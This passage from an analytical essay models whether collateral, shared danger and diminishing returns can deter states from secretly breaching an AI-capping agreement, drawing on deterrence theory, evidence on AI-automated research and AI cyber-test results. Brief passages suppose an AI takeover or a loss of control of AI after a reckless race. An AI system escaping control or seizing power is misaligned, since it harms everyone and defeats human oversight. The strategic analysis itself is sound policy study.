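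Fearon puts most weight on this last problem. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and he doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds for an event it can't test. A defender could also get around a perfect missile shield, for example by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. If the oceans became transparent, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He admits he has no answer if an AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may even help the side that is hiding. He calls this a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

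*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case that second-strike forces have survived because defeating them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the leading country. That country could then afford radar satellites that look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also destroy silos with much smaller warheads. This could reduce deaths from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, which might make a leader more willing to order the attack.

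In Pimpale's example, the interceptor gains the advantage only when its price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would only make it as cheap as the missile, and the defender could still add decoys that cost far less than either. Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 49–69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all that work for nothing, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and cheaper parts. Pimpale gives the plausible example of a navigation sensor that can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. It is hard to know how typical that is.

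Much of the disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each side to counter the other's moves, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. But they mention that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, and the Soviets were slow to adapt. Even then, the Navy could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal. Lalwani says that a very fast AI takeoff could change the calculation.

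*AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), shows how a country might fall behind. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a century of progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of the twelve had gone on its first patrol. Decoys and netting can be deployed quickly, but new submarines can't, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic defences generally take a very long time to modify. None of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident of predicting the outcome.

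The sceptics seem more likely to be right about a lead of a year or two, because the attacker would have to build new equipment and then succeed everywhere at once with it. Their case is weaker if the lead lasts a decade and the other side can't copy the technology. An attacker also doesn't need to be certain of escaping retaliation. At −90 in the table above, a state with W = 10 would attack once it was more than 91% sure, and AI might convince its leaders of that whether or not it was true.

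Mistaken fear is a danger, as well as mistaken confidence. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that a state may attack its rival's AI projects because it wrongly believes the rival will soon be able to disarm it. A government with the same fear might automate more of its nuclear response. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to use AI more dangerously the less they trust their second strike. More automation would make the penalty harder for a winner to cancel, but it would also cause more false alarms. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would prefer that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's lead without striking first.

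## How likely is one breach to win a decisive advantage?

The stake needed to deter a breach depends heavily on p, the chance that the breach wins. No state has ever tried to dominate the world with AI, so p can't be estimated from past attempts, as the success rate of coups can. Researchers instead have an argument about how a lead in AI might become dominance, and some evidence about its early steps.

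### From automated research to dominance

The argument starts with AI research. People at AI companies write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Once AI systems can do most of this work, a developer can run thousands of copies day and night, and each improved system helps build the next. Many writers call this feedback an intelligence explosion.

Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) that a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. That side could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, perhaps with entirely new weapons. The advantage would be decisive only if the rivals neither copied the technology nor struck back in time.

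A lead can become more valuable without getting longer. Suppose two states follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If progress becomes seven times faster, the follower is still six months behind, but six months now brings as much progress as three and a half years did before.

Whether progress would keep speeding up depends on how quickly research gets harder. For a hypothetical developer with a fixed number of chips and an AI that does all the research, r is the number of times the AI's efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

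| r | Efficiency after total research doubles | Time the next doubling takes | A rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 1.4 times as long | Gradually draws level |
| 1 | Twice as high | The same | Stays behind by a fixed ratio |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half as long | Falls further and further behind |

When r is 2, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Two years before that date, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. One month before the date, it is 49 times as efficient. Real progress would level off at some point, because experiments take time and need chips and electricity, and a follower on the same path would reach the same level six months later. The leader would have to win within those six months or use them to stop the follower.

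The argument therefore depends mostly on a small lead becoming large and lasting. If the lead stays at a few months, several states would have similar AI even if research were fully automated, and none would have time to prepare a disarming strike.

### Why a lead may stay small

A decisive advantage depends more on the size of the lead than on being first. Delaney argues that the United States wouldn't automatically dominate China by reaching superintelligence a week earlier. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, illustrates the point with numbered levels of ability, where an AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29.

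They give several reasons to think a gap of that size would be hard to open. Extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, so moving the frontier costs more than catching up with it. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of a leader's public model (distillation), and spies may be able to steal the model itself. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 can hold off the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no quick fix would take them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival that feared domination might also resort to sabotage or missiles.

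Their last reason is that a fast, careless intelligence explosion makes the defector more likely to lose control of its AI. A state wins only if it keeps that control, so an AI takeover counts as a failed breach in the model, even if the defector had left every other state far behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that these arguments are not conclusive. AI might find more efficient ways to train AI, which would let a leader pull away without more chips, and it might help companies prevent theft. Still, they think the arguments justify a modest cut in the expected benefit of racing. In their original payoff table, where the numbers only rank the outcomes, a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if nobody races. The cut lowers the 4 to 3, so a state no longer gains by racing when the other side holds back.

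History gives some support to the sceptics. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed armed forces, and doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gained most from such technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades, rather than by inventing them first.

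Studies of business also suggest that being first is a fragile advantage. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) looked at 48 new products and found that copying one cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that 47% of the firms that pioneered a market failed.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are now too complex for a rival to reproduce, even with extensive espionage, and cite China's long struggle to build good jet engines. An AI model is easier to steal than a jet engine because it is a computer file, but the thief still needs chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

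An advantage may also be temporary. Patell and Guest suggest that a state's adversaries might expect to catch up in AI eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage in the meantime. A state with a temporary lead could still do great damage, but it wouldn't have the lasting dominance that makes the prize so large.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most striking evidence of acceleration is a record of pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

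*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses results from 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

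A sevenfold speed-up would be very good evidence for an intelligence explosion if AI research agents had caused it, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then used the ideas and chips it had accumulated, which it could do only once.

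The record fits that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the new pace looks fast partly because the old one was so slow. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve but stressed that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of ability show no break in trend where OpenAI's loss does, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*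 (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs.

Figures on daily work are better evidence of whether AI is doing the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

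A 46% share wouldn't produce an explosion. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. Agents would have to do 86% of the work to make it seven times as fast. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.9, because people choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI doubts that overall progress will rise as fast as such measures. But if the share kept doubling every seven months, it would pass 86% within a year.

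Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He said this in an interview published in November (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it doesn't show how much slower the lab would have been without AI.

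AI agents still depend on people to direct the research. At OpenAI, people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In October the research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could automate its own work, using 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Because Epoch studies AI rather than building it, the test is only indirect evidence about the research that an intelligence explosion would need.

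Earlier accelerations spread from one company to another instead of compounding. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and was two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (running notes, begun in 2024) and found that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The industry's frontier didn't start advancing four times as fast, as it might have if the second speed-up had built on the first. Anthropic seems to have adopted what OpenAI had found, and then caught up.

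Epoch AI also found that the acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration. Much of AI research is programming, so these findings give little reason to doubt the first step of the argument, that AI can speed up AI research. They give more reason to doubt the later steps, because a government can't check a plan to disarm its rivals by running it repeatedly.

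### How far ahead is the leader?

China's best models appear to be about half a year behind America's. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this roughly indicates the gap between the countries. The real gap could be wider, since American companies have stronger unreleased models, or narrower, if Chinese companies are also holding some back.

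Several American companies share that lead. In the same month, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model just below them. A company in breach would start with a lead of weeks, if any.

Half a year can still matter a lot in a single field. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra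 succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

Models have gone from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding at it within one generation. Particular tasks have a finishing line, even though Delaney is right that superintelligence does not, so a modest gap in general ability can leave one state able to do something its rival cannot yet do. A state six months behind might have a model that can break into only poorly defended networks, while its rival's model can break into well-defended ones.

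Breaking into a network is far from dominating a country. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. There is also little sign from real wars that hacking alone is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large impact, even in conflicts between leading cyber powers. But those attacks predate models like these, so they may understate what a state could now do.

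### How a breach differs from an open race

Most writing on decisive advantage is about an open race, in which a country puts everything it has into AI. A country that breaks an agreement capping AI is in a worse position. It starts near parity with its rivals, because the agreement held everyone to the same level. It has to hide its project, so it can use only a fraction of its chips and researchers. And its rivals can resume work as soon as they notice the breach.

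Suppose a state hides a project for 18 months with a tenth of the resources it would use openly, while its rivals stand still. If the speed of research is proportional to resources, the project makes as much progress as it would have made openly in 1.8 months. That probably underestimates the defector's progress, since ten times the resources rarely make research ten times as fast. If speed rises with the square root of resources, the figure is 5.7 months. Even this is less than the current gap between American and Chinese models, which hasn't let the United States dominate China.

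The result changes if AI makes research seven times as fast, but it depends on who has that AI:

| How speed depends on resources | Progress in the secret project, in months of unaided open research | Time rivals need to match it if they have the same AI | Time rivals need if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 12.6 | 1.8 months | 12.6 months |
| By the square root | 39.8 | 5.7 months | 39.8 months |

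If the rivals already have equally capable AI researchers, they can reach the level of the defector's project within six months of resuming work at full scale. The defector will have advanced further by then, but its lead in time will not have grown. If only the defector has such AI researchers, the rivals may need more than three years to catch up, unless they steal the model. A breach is therefore most dangerous when the agreed limit is just below the level at which AI can take over research, because a small secret advance then gives the defector a speed-up that nobody else has. Setting the limit well below that level would lower p, the chance that a breach wins a decisive advantage, and so deter breaches more than a modest increase in the stake would.

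A defector has an advantage that a racer lacks, because its rivals have stopped. How long they stay stopped depends on how soon they detect the breach. The defector's position also improves as the agreement ages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect chips and algorithms to keep improving during a halt, so that large data centres eventually become unnecessary. A project too big to hide in the agreement's first year might fit into an ordinary building by its tenth. OpenAI's jump in 2026, if gw explains it correctly, shows how much delayed progress can arrive within months once a developer resumes work. But the defector's rivals would have the same backlog to draw on.

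Secrecy also makes it difficult to turn better AI into power. A state that wants to overwhelm its rivals has to build drones, interceptors or factories in large numbers, and satellites can detect much of that. It could keep its AI hidden and use it only for research and cyberattacks, but it would then give up most of the industrial strength that the argument for dominance relies on. A company acting against its own government's wishes would have worse odds, because the police could enter its data centres.

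### Putting a number on p

A breach wins a decisive advantage only if AI greatly speeds up research, the resulting lead becomes large and lasts, the defector turns that lead into power, and rivals fail to copy it or strike back in time. The probability of winning, p, is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The table uses the same values as before, with C at 1, F at 0.8 and every failed defector paying, so a stake above 0.8 is impossible.

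| Chance of each step | p | Stake needed if W = 2 | Stake needed if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | None | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 2.64 (impossible) |
| 90% | 0.66 | 1.71 (impossible) | 16.97 (impossible) |

If a small hidden project breached the agreement in late 2026, when the rivals were near parity, the first row looks closer to the truth than the last. AI does a growing share of AI research, but public evidence doesn't show that a lead compounds, and a secret project would struggle to gain a lead of more than half a year. This judgement could soon be out of date, because it depends on agents still needing people to direct their research. It is also of little use for judging a breach by a state that already had the only AI able to do research by itself.

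With a modest prize, this is precise enough to be useful, because a party will comply without a deposit as long as p is below 0.17. When the prize W is 10, p must be below 0.02 without a deposit, or below 0.10 with the largest possible deposit. A custodian could not determine from any evidence available today whether p is 0.02, 0.06 or 0.12.

Governments may have to guess with even less information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually close access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even people who could see all of that evidence could plausibly interpret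 much of it in several ways.

Officials will act on their own estimate of p. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. That figure concerns Chinese leaders' expectations and assumes an American monopoly, so it isn't an estimate of p. But a government that expects to lose its power to a rival's superintelligence presumably expects its own to have the same effect on the rival. If it also overestimates its chance of secretly developing superintelligence first, a custodian who sets the stake according to the evidence will set it too low.

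## How much is winning worth to those who could win?

Russell's and Acemoglu's very different figures for the economic effects of AI concern the size of the prize. The ceiling p ≤ C/W depends only on how much the people who could order a breach value complying relative to winning. One government might risk ruin for a province, while another might hardly want half the world even if it could gain it.

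Suppose complying leaves a state with 30% of the world's resources and winning gives it all of them. Winning more than triples what the state owns, but its leaders may not value winning three times as much as complying. The table assumes that losing everything is worth zero to them.

| How value rises with resources | W/C | Highest chance of winning at which the largest stake deters |
|---|---|---|
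| In proportion | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| With the square root | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Hardly at all beyond 30% | 1.1 | 0.91 |

The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so leaders of the second kind get about 55% of the greatest possible value from 30% of the resources. A 50% chance of owning the world would tempt leaders of the first kind to breach, but not the other two kinds, although all three face the same prize and deposit.

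### Diminishing returns

People have diminishing returns to wealth when each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use this to argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. In the model, a party that keeps 20% by complying therefore has a ceiling above 0.20.

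How much winning is worth depends on how fast the returns to wealth diminish. Economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 if value rises in proportion to wealth, 0.5 if it rises with the square root of wealth, and 1 if it rises with the logarithm. At 1, every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same value. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4.

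Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a contest between the United States and China in which each values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser is left with 1, but the two could agree to take 5,000 each. Going from 1 unit to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and going from 1 to 5,000 takes about 3.7, so each country prefers the even split unless its chance of winning exceeds 3.7/4, or about 0.925. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to either country as a guaranteed 100 units. With a risk-aversion index of 1.4 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.99.

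These limits are high partly because the loser is left with so little. If the loser kept 1,000 units, the limit with logarithmic values would drop from 0.925 to 0.70. A defector that fails may keep much more than that, and an escrow is meant to take it away.

Diminishing returns also make a partial stake more effective. Suppose complying brings half the world's resources and a failed breach leaves the defector with 40%. This matches the earlier example, where W is 2 and F is 0.8. The custodian here always collects the stake after a failed breach.

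| Share of the failed defector's resources forfeited | Limit on p if value is proportional | Limit on p if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| One tenth | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Nine tenths | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The logarithmic limits are higher because each further loss hurts more as a party gets poorer. This effect is small if the stake is tiny. By the rough estimate used earlier, staking all of China's foreign reserves would raise the logarithmic limit only from 0.24 to 0.25.

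Returns to power may diminish too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That seems right for most people, but it may not hold for those who run states or AI companies. They have usually competed for power for decades, and someone who was soon satisfied with it would probably have dropped out.

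### Would a much larger economy weaken the motive?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could make the world so rich that fighting over shares would be foolish. Two parties start with half a unit each. If the economy grows by 50%, an even split gives each of them 0.75. A party that grabs 90% gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. If the economy grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each party 500. A party that grabs 90% gets 900, but the other still has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

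An even split of the larger economy would give each party a thousand times what it started with, or three tenfold steps on a logarithmic scale. Grabbing 90% instead would add only a quarter of a step. Drexler concludes that the attempt isn't worth making, because it would provoke a conflict in which the grabber could lose all three steps.

The quarter step is the same size in both economies, however, because 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. Growth increases what a party can lose without making the larger share any less attractive in logarithmic terms. A later essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, acknowledges in a footnote that logarithms don't describe real motives well over such a range. Most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. But according to the footnote, this holds only if decision-makers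 choose once for the whole expansion. A government that reconsidered its position every year as the economy grew would get used to each new level of wealth and might find doubling it attractive again.

Growth helps an escrow only if a failed defector misses out on it. Suppose values are logarithmic and a failed defector is left with the half unit it started with. The ceiling is then 0.37 if the economy grows by 50% and 0.91 if it grows a thousandfold. But a custodian holding today's gold and chips can't take away a share of future output. If a failed defector would still end up with a tenth of the economy, the ceiling is 0.70 however much the economy grows.

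Growth also does little for goals that depend on being ahead of others. If every country becomes a thousand times richer, there is still only one richest country. The essay accepts that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". It is more hopeful about security and says that good defences could keep a country safe from a much richer neighbour, but it leaves the details to further work.

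MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to worry about those details. If growth keeps accelerating, a country with a small lead pulls further ahead over time, as a developer could when AI research accelerates. A country could also claim most of the solar system's resources before others got there. It might then dominate other countries without attacking them or making them poorer. A government that cares about its independence would have reason to fear this even if its citizens were becoming rich.

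### Who would still want everything?

Leaders who mainly want security and a comfortable life come closest to the last row of the first table. An agreement that reliably protects them gives them most of what they want, so W/C may be near 1.1. The leaders of South Korea and Taiwan who gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure may have been like this.

An ideologue who wants the whole future shaped in one way may get little from partial success. If 70% of the world would go on living in what he considers sin or oppression, he may value his 30% at only a tenth of winning, and the ceiling is then 0.10. This makes him harder to deter than someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity.

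Others may want more of something without limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the examples of a person who wants to own galaxies as collector's items and one who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Some altruists also have unlimited goals, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. Company boards may treat money almost this way, because investors who own shares in many firms care mostly about the average return and can tolerate the ruin of one firm.

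Technology could make such goals more common. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom expects diminishing returns to make compromise easier, but notes that returns may diminish less in future if resources can buy extra time to live. A billionaire today soon runs out of hours to enjoy his money, but with life extension he might not.

*Convergence and Compromise* also replies to Drexler that most people have some wants that are easy to satisfy and others that aren't. As they get richer, they satisfy the easy ones, and a growing share of their spending goes to the wants that are hardest to satisfy.

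For example, a leader might get a value of 1 from safety and comfort, which 30% of the world's resources fully provide. He also has a grand project, whose value is proportional to the resources he spends on it and would be 0.1 if he spent all of the world's. Complying is worth 1.03 to him and winning is worth 1.10, so the ceiling is 0.94. If he expects the economy to grow a thousandfold, the project could be worth up to 100. Complying is then worth 31 and winning 101, so the ceiling drops to 0.31. Growth therefore makes this leader more willing to gamble on winning, even though it makes Drexler's negotiators more generous.

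It is hard to say how many leaders resemble him. *Convergence and Compromise* says that values on a cosmic scale are very unusual today. It also estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. This weakly suggests that wealth alone doesn't lead people to pursue altruistic projects, but it doesn't show whether wealth would lead them to pursue unlimited selfish ones.

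### Fear of losing

A government may also breach because it is afraid that its rival will. In the earlier example, suspicion that cut C from 1 to 0.7 lowered the ceiling from 0.50 to 0.35. C falls that far if officials see a 30% chance that the rival will breach and win, and losing is worth nothing to them. (Their own chance of winning might fall too, because they could be racing a rival that had already started.)

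Fear alone can lead officials to breach an agreement. Suppose they have no wish to rule anyone and value winning at 1, the same as a secure agreement. If they trust their rival completely, W equals C, and they gain nothing from a breach even if they are certain to win. If they see a 30% chance of losing to the rival while they comply, they will breach once their own chance of winning is above 70%. Diminishing returns can't restrain them, because they want nothing beyond safety.

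MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar pressure towards war, known as Thucydides' Trap, in which a leading power fights a challenger while it is still ahead. A participant in *Superintelligence 28* argues that whoever gets superintelligence first must use it to suppress everyone else, because several centres of power would almost certainly end up in a cyberwar or worse. Leaders who believe this will see domination as self-defence and will be as hard to deter as leaders who want conquest.

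When both sides post a stake, each deposit gives the other side a reason to feel safer. If the rival's deposit lowers the officials' estimate of the chance of a successful breach from 30% to 10%, C rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The ceiling then rises from 0.35 to 0.45 when W is 2, and from 0.70 to 0.90 for the officials who want only safety, even though their own deposit hasn't changed. The rival may then feel safer too, because its opponent is less frightened. For two governments that fear each other more than they want to dominate, this reassurance could matter more than the threat of losing their own assets.

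A deposit is least reassuring when it comes from the most dangerous kind of rival, one that is confident it would win by cheating. A rival that secretly puts its chance of winning at 90%, and expects winners to keep their stakes, would expect to lose only a tenth of its deposit on average by cheating. It could therefore hand over a large sum almost as readily as an honest party would, so its willingness to do so reveals little about its plans.

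### Astronomical and infinite prizes

Some estimates of the prize extend to other galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining life of the universe, or 10⁵⁸ or more if the minds were digital. If complying meant that humanity stayed on Earth and had 10¹⁷ lives (ten billion a century for a billion years), officials who valued every life equally would consider winning at least 10¹⁸ times better than complying. The ceiling would be almost zero, and no stake could deter them from a breach with even a one-in-a-billion chance of success. At any fixed chance of winning, a large enough prize outweighs any given finite penalty.

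Diminishing returns greatly change the result. If the same officials valued lives by the logarithm of their number, with a single life counting as zero, 10³⁵ lives would be worth only about twice as much as 10¹⁷, and the ceiling would be 0.49.

Complying doesn't usually mean giving up the resources of space, either. A state that keeps 30% of the future by complying has a W/C of 3.3 under proportional values, whether that future holds billions of lives or 10⁵⁸, because the size of the prize cancels out. A temporary halt would only postpone the prize, and Bostrom and colleagues think long delays may matter little to patient actors. An astronomical prize is a serious problem for an escrow mainly when officials believe that the agreement would permanently rule out the prize or that a rival would take all of it.

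An ageing ruler could be an exception. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon lead to treatments that greatly extend life, so people who care a lot about their own survival may want it quickly. A ruler who expects to die before a ten-year halt ends might see very little value in complying, even if he has no interest in other galaxies, and the threat of losing his country's gold would then mean little to him.

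If the prize has infinite value, officials can't use expected value to choose between breaching and complying. Breaching has infinite expected value if it has any chance of success, and so does complying if it leaves any chance of winning the prize later. Officials could instead choose whichever option gave them the better chance of winning. Forfeiting money would then matter to them only if it also made the prize harder to win.

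Few people seem to reason like this. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used logarithmic values to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game whose average payout is infinite. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although some prominent people recommended it. This restraint is weak evidence that American leaders had modest aims, since they had few bombs and good reason to doubt an attack would succeed.

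Most people's wishes may also come to matter less. Today, a ruler with extreme aims needs soldiers and officials, who mostly want ordinary lives and would lose them if his gamble failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI systems loyal to a ruler could do these people's jobs, which would remove their power to abandon or overthrow him. Whether a stake deterred his country would then depend on how much he wanted to win.

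## Can shared danger and future dealings deter where collateral cannot?

A state that breaks an agreement in order to build superintelligence might lose control of it, with catastrophic results for itself and everyone else. Unlike a forfeited deposit, this penalty doesn't need a custodian to collect it, and a defector that has beaten all its rivals can't cancel it.

The earlier formulas counted a loss of control as one kind of failed breach. To see its effect separately, let d be the chance that a breach ends in a catastrophe that leaves the defector with nothing, and let p be the chance of winning if it doesn't. If complying avoids the danger altogether, the largest possible stake now deters as long as

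p ≤ C / [(1 − d)W]

With d at 20%, this ceiling rises from 0.50 to 0.63 when W is 2, and from 0.10 to 0.13 when W is 10. For a party that is certain to win unless catastrophe strikes, the risk of catastrophe needed to deter it is the same as the chance of nuclear retaliation calculated earlier. If officials value extinction at −90, a 9% risk is enough even when W is 10.

But the calculation assumes that complying avoids the danger. If a rival will build the same AI anyway, a state that complies gives up the prize and still faces the danger.

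### When danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this problem as a short game in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without seeing the other's choice. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose K, which stands for shared dangers such as an uncontrolled AI or a war.

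Suppose a country expects its rival to keep to the baseline. By accelerating, it raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B. It also brings the shared cost on itself. Restraint is therefore stable if

K > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3, the temptation to accelerate is 0.2 × 100 = 20. A shared loss of 25 outweighs this temptation, but a loss of 10 does not. The table gives one country's average payoff.

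| Its choice | K = 10, rival restrains | K = 10, rival accelerates | K = 25, rival restrains | K = 25, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 50 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Accelerate | 60 | 40 | 45 | 25 |

When K is 10, each country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When K is 25, they are in a coordination game, and each prefers to match the other's choice.

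A country that is sure its rival will accelerate gains 20 by accelerating too. It will suffer the shared harm K whatever it does, so the size of K doesn't affect its choice. If it instead thinks its rival will restrain with probability b, restraint is the better choice when bK exceeds 20. It must therefore be more than 80% confident that its rival will restrain if K is 25, and more than 20% confident if K is 100.

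Abraham and colleagues don't include an escrow, but one is easy to add. When K is 10 and the rival restrains, the temptation exceeds the shared cost by 10, so a stake that a country forfeits whenever it accelerates must exceed 10. If an accelerating country forfeits its stake only when it loses the race, which happens 30% of the time, the stake must exceed 33. If a country is sure its rival will accelerate, the danger no longer offsets any of the temptation, so the stake must exceed the full 20. If only losers forfeit, that stake must exceed 40, since two accelerating countries each lose half the time.

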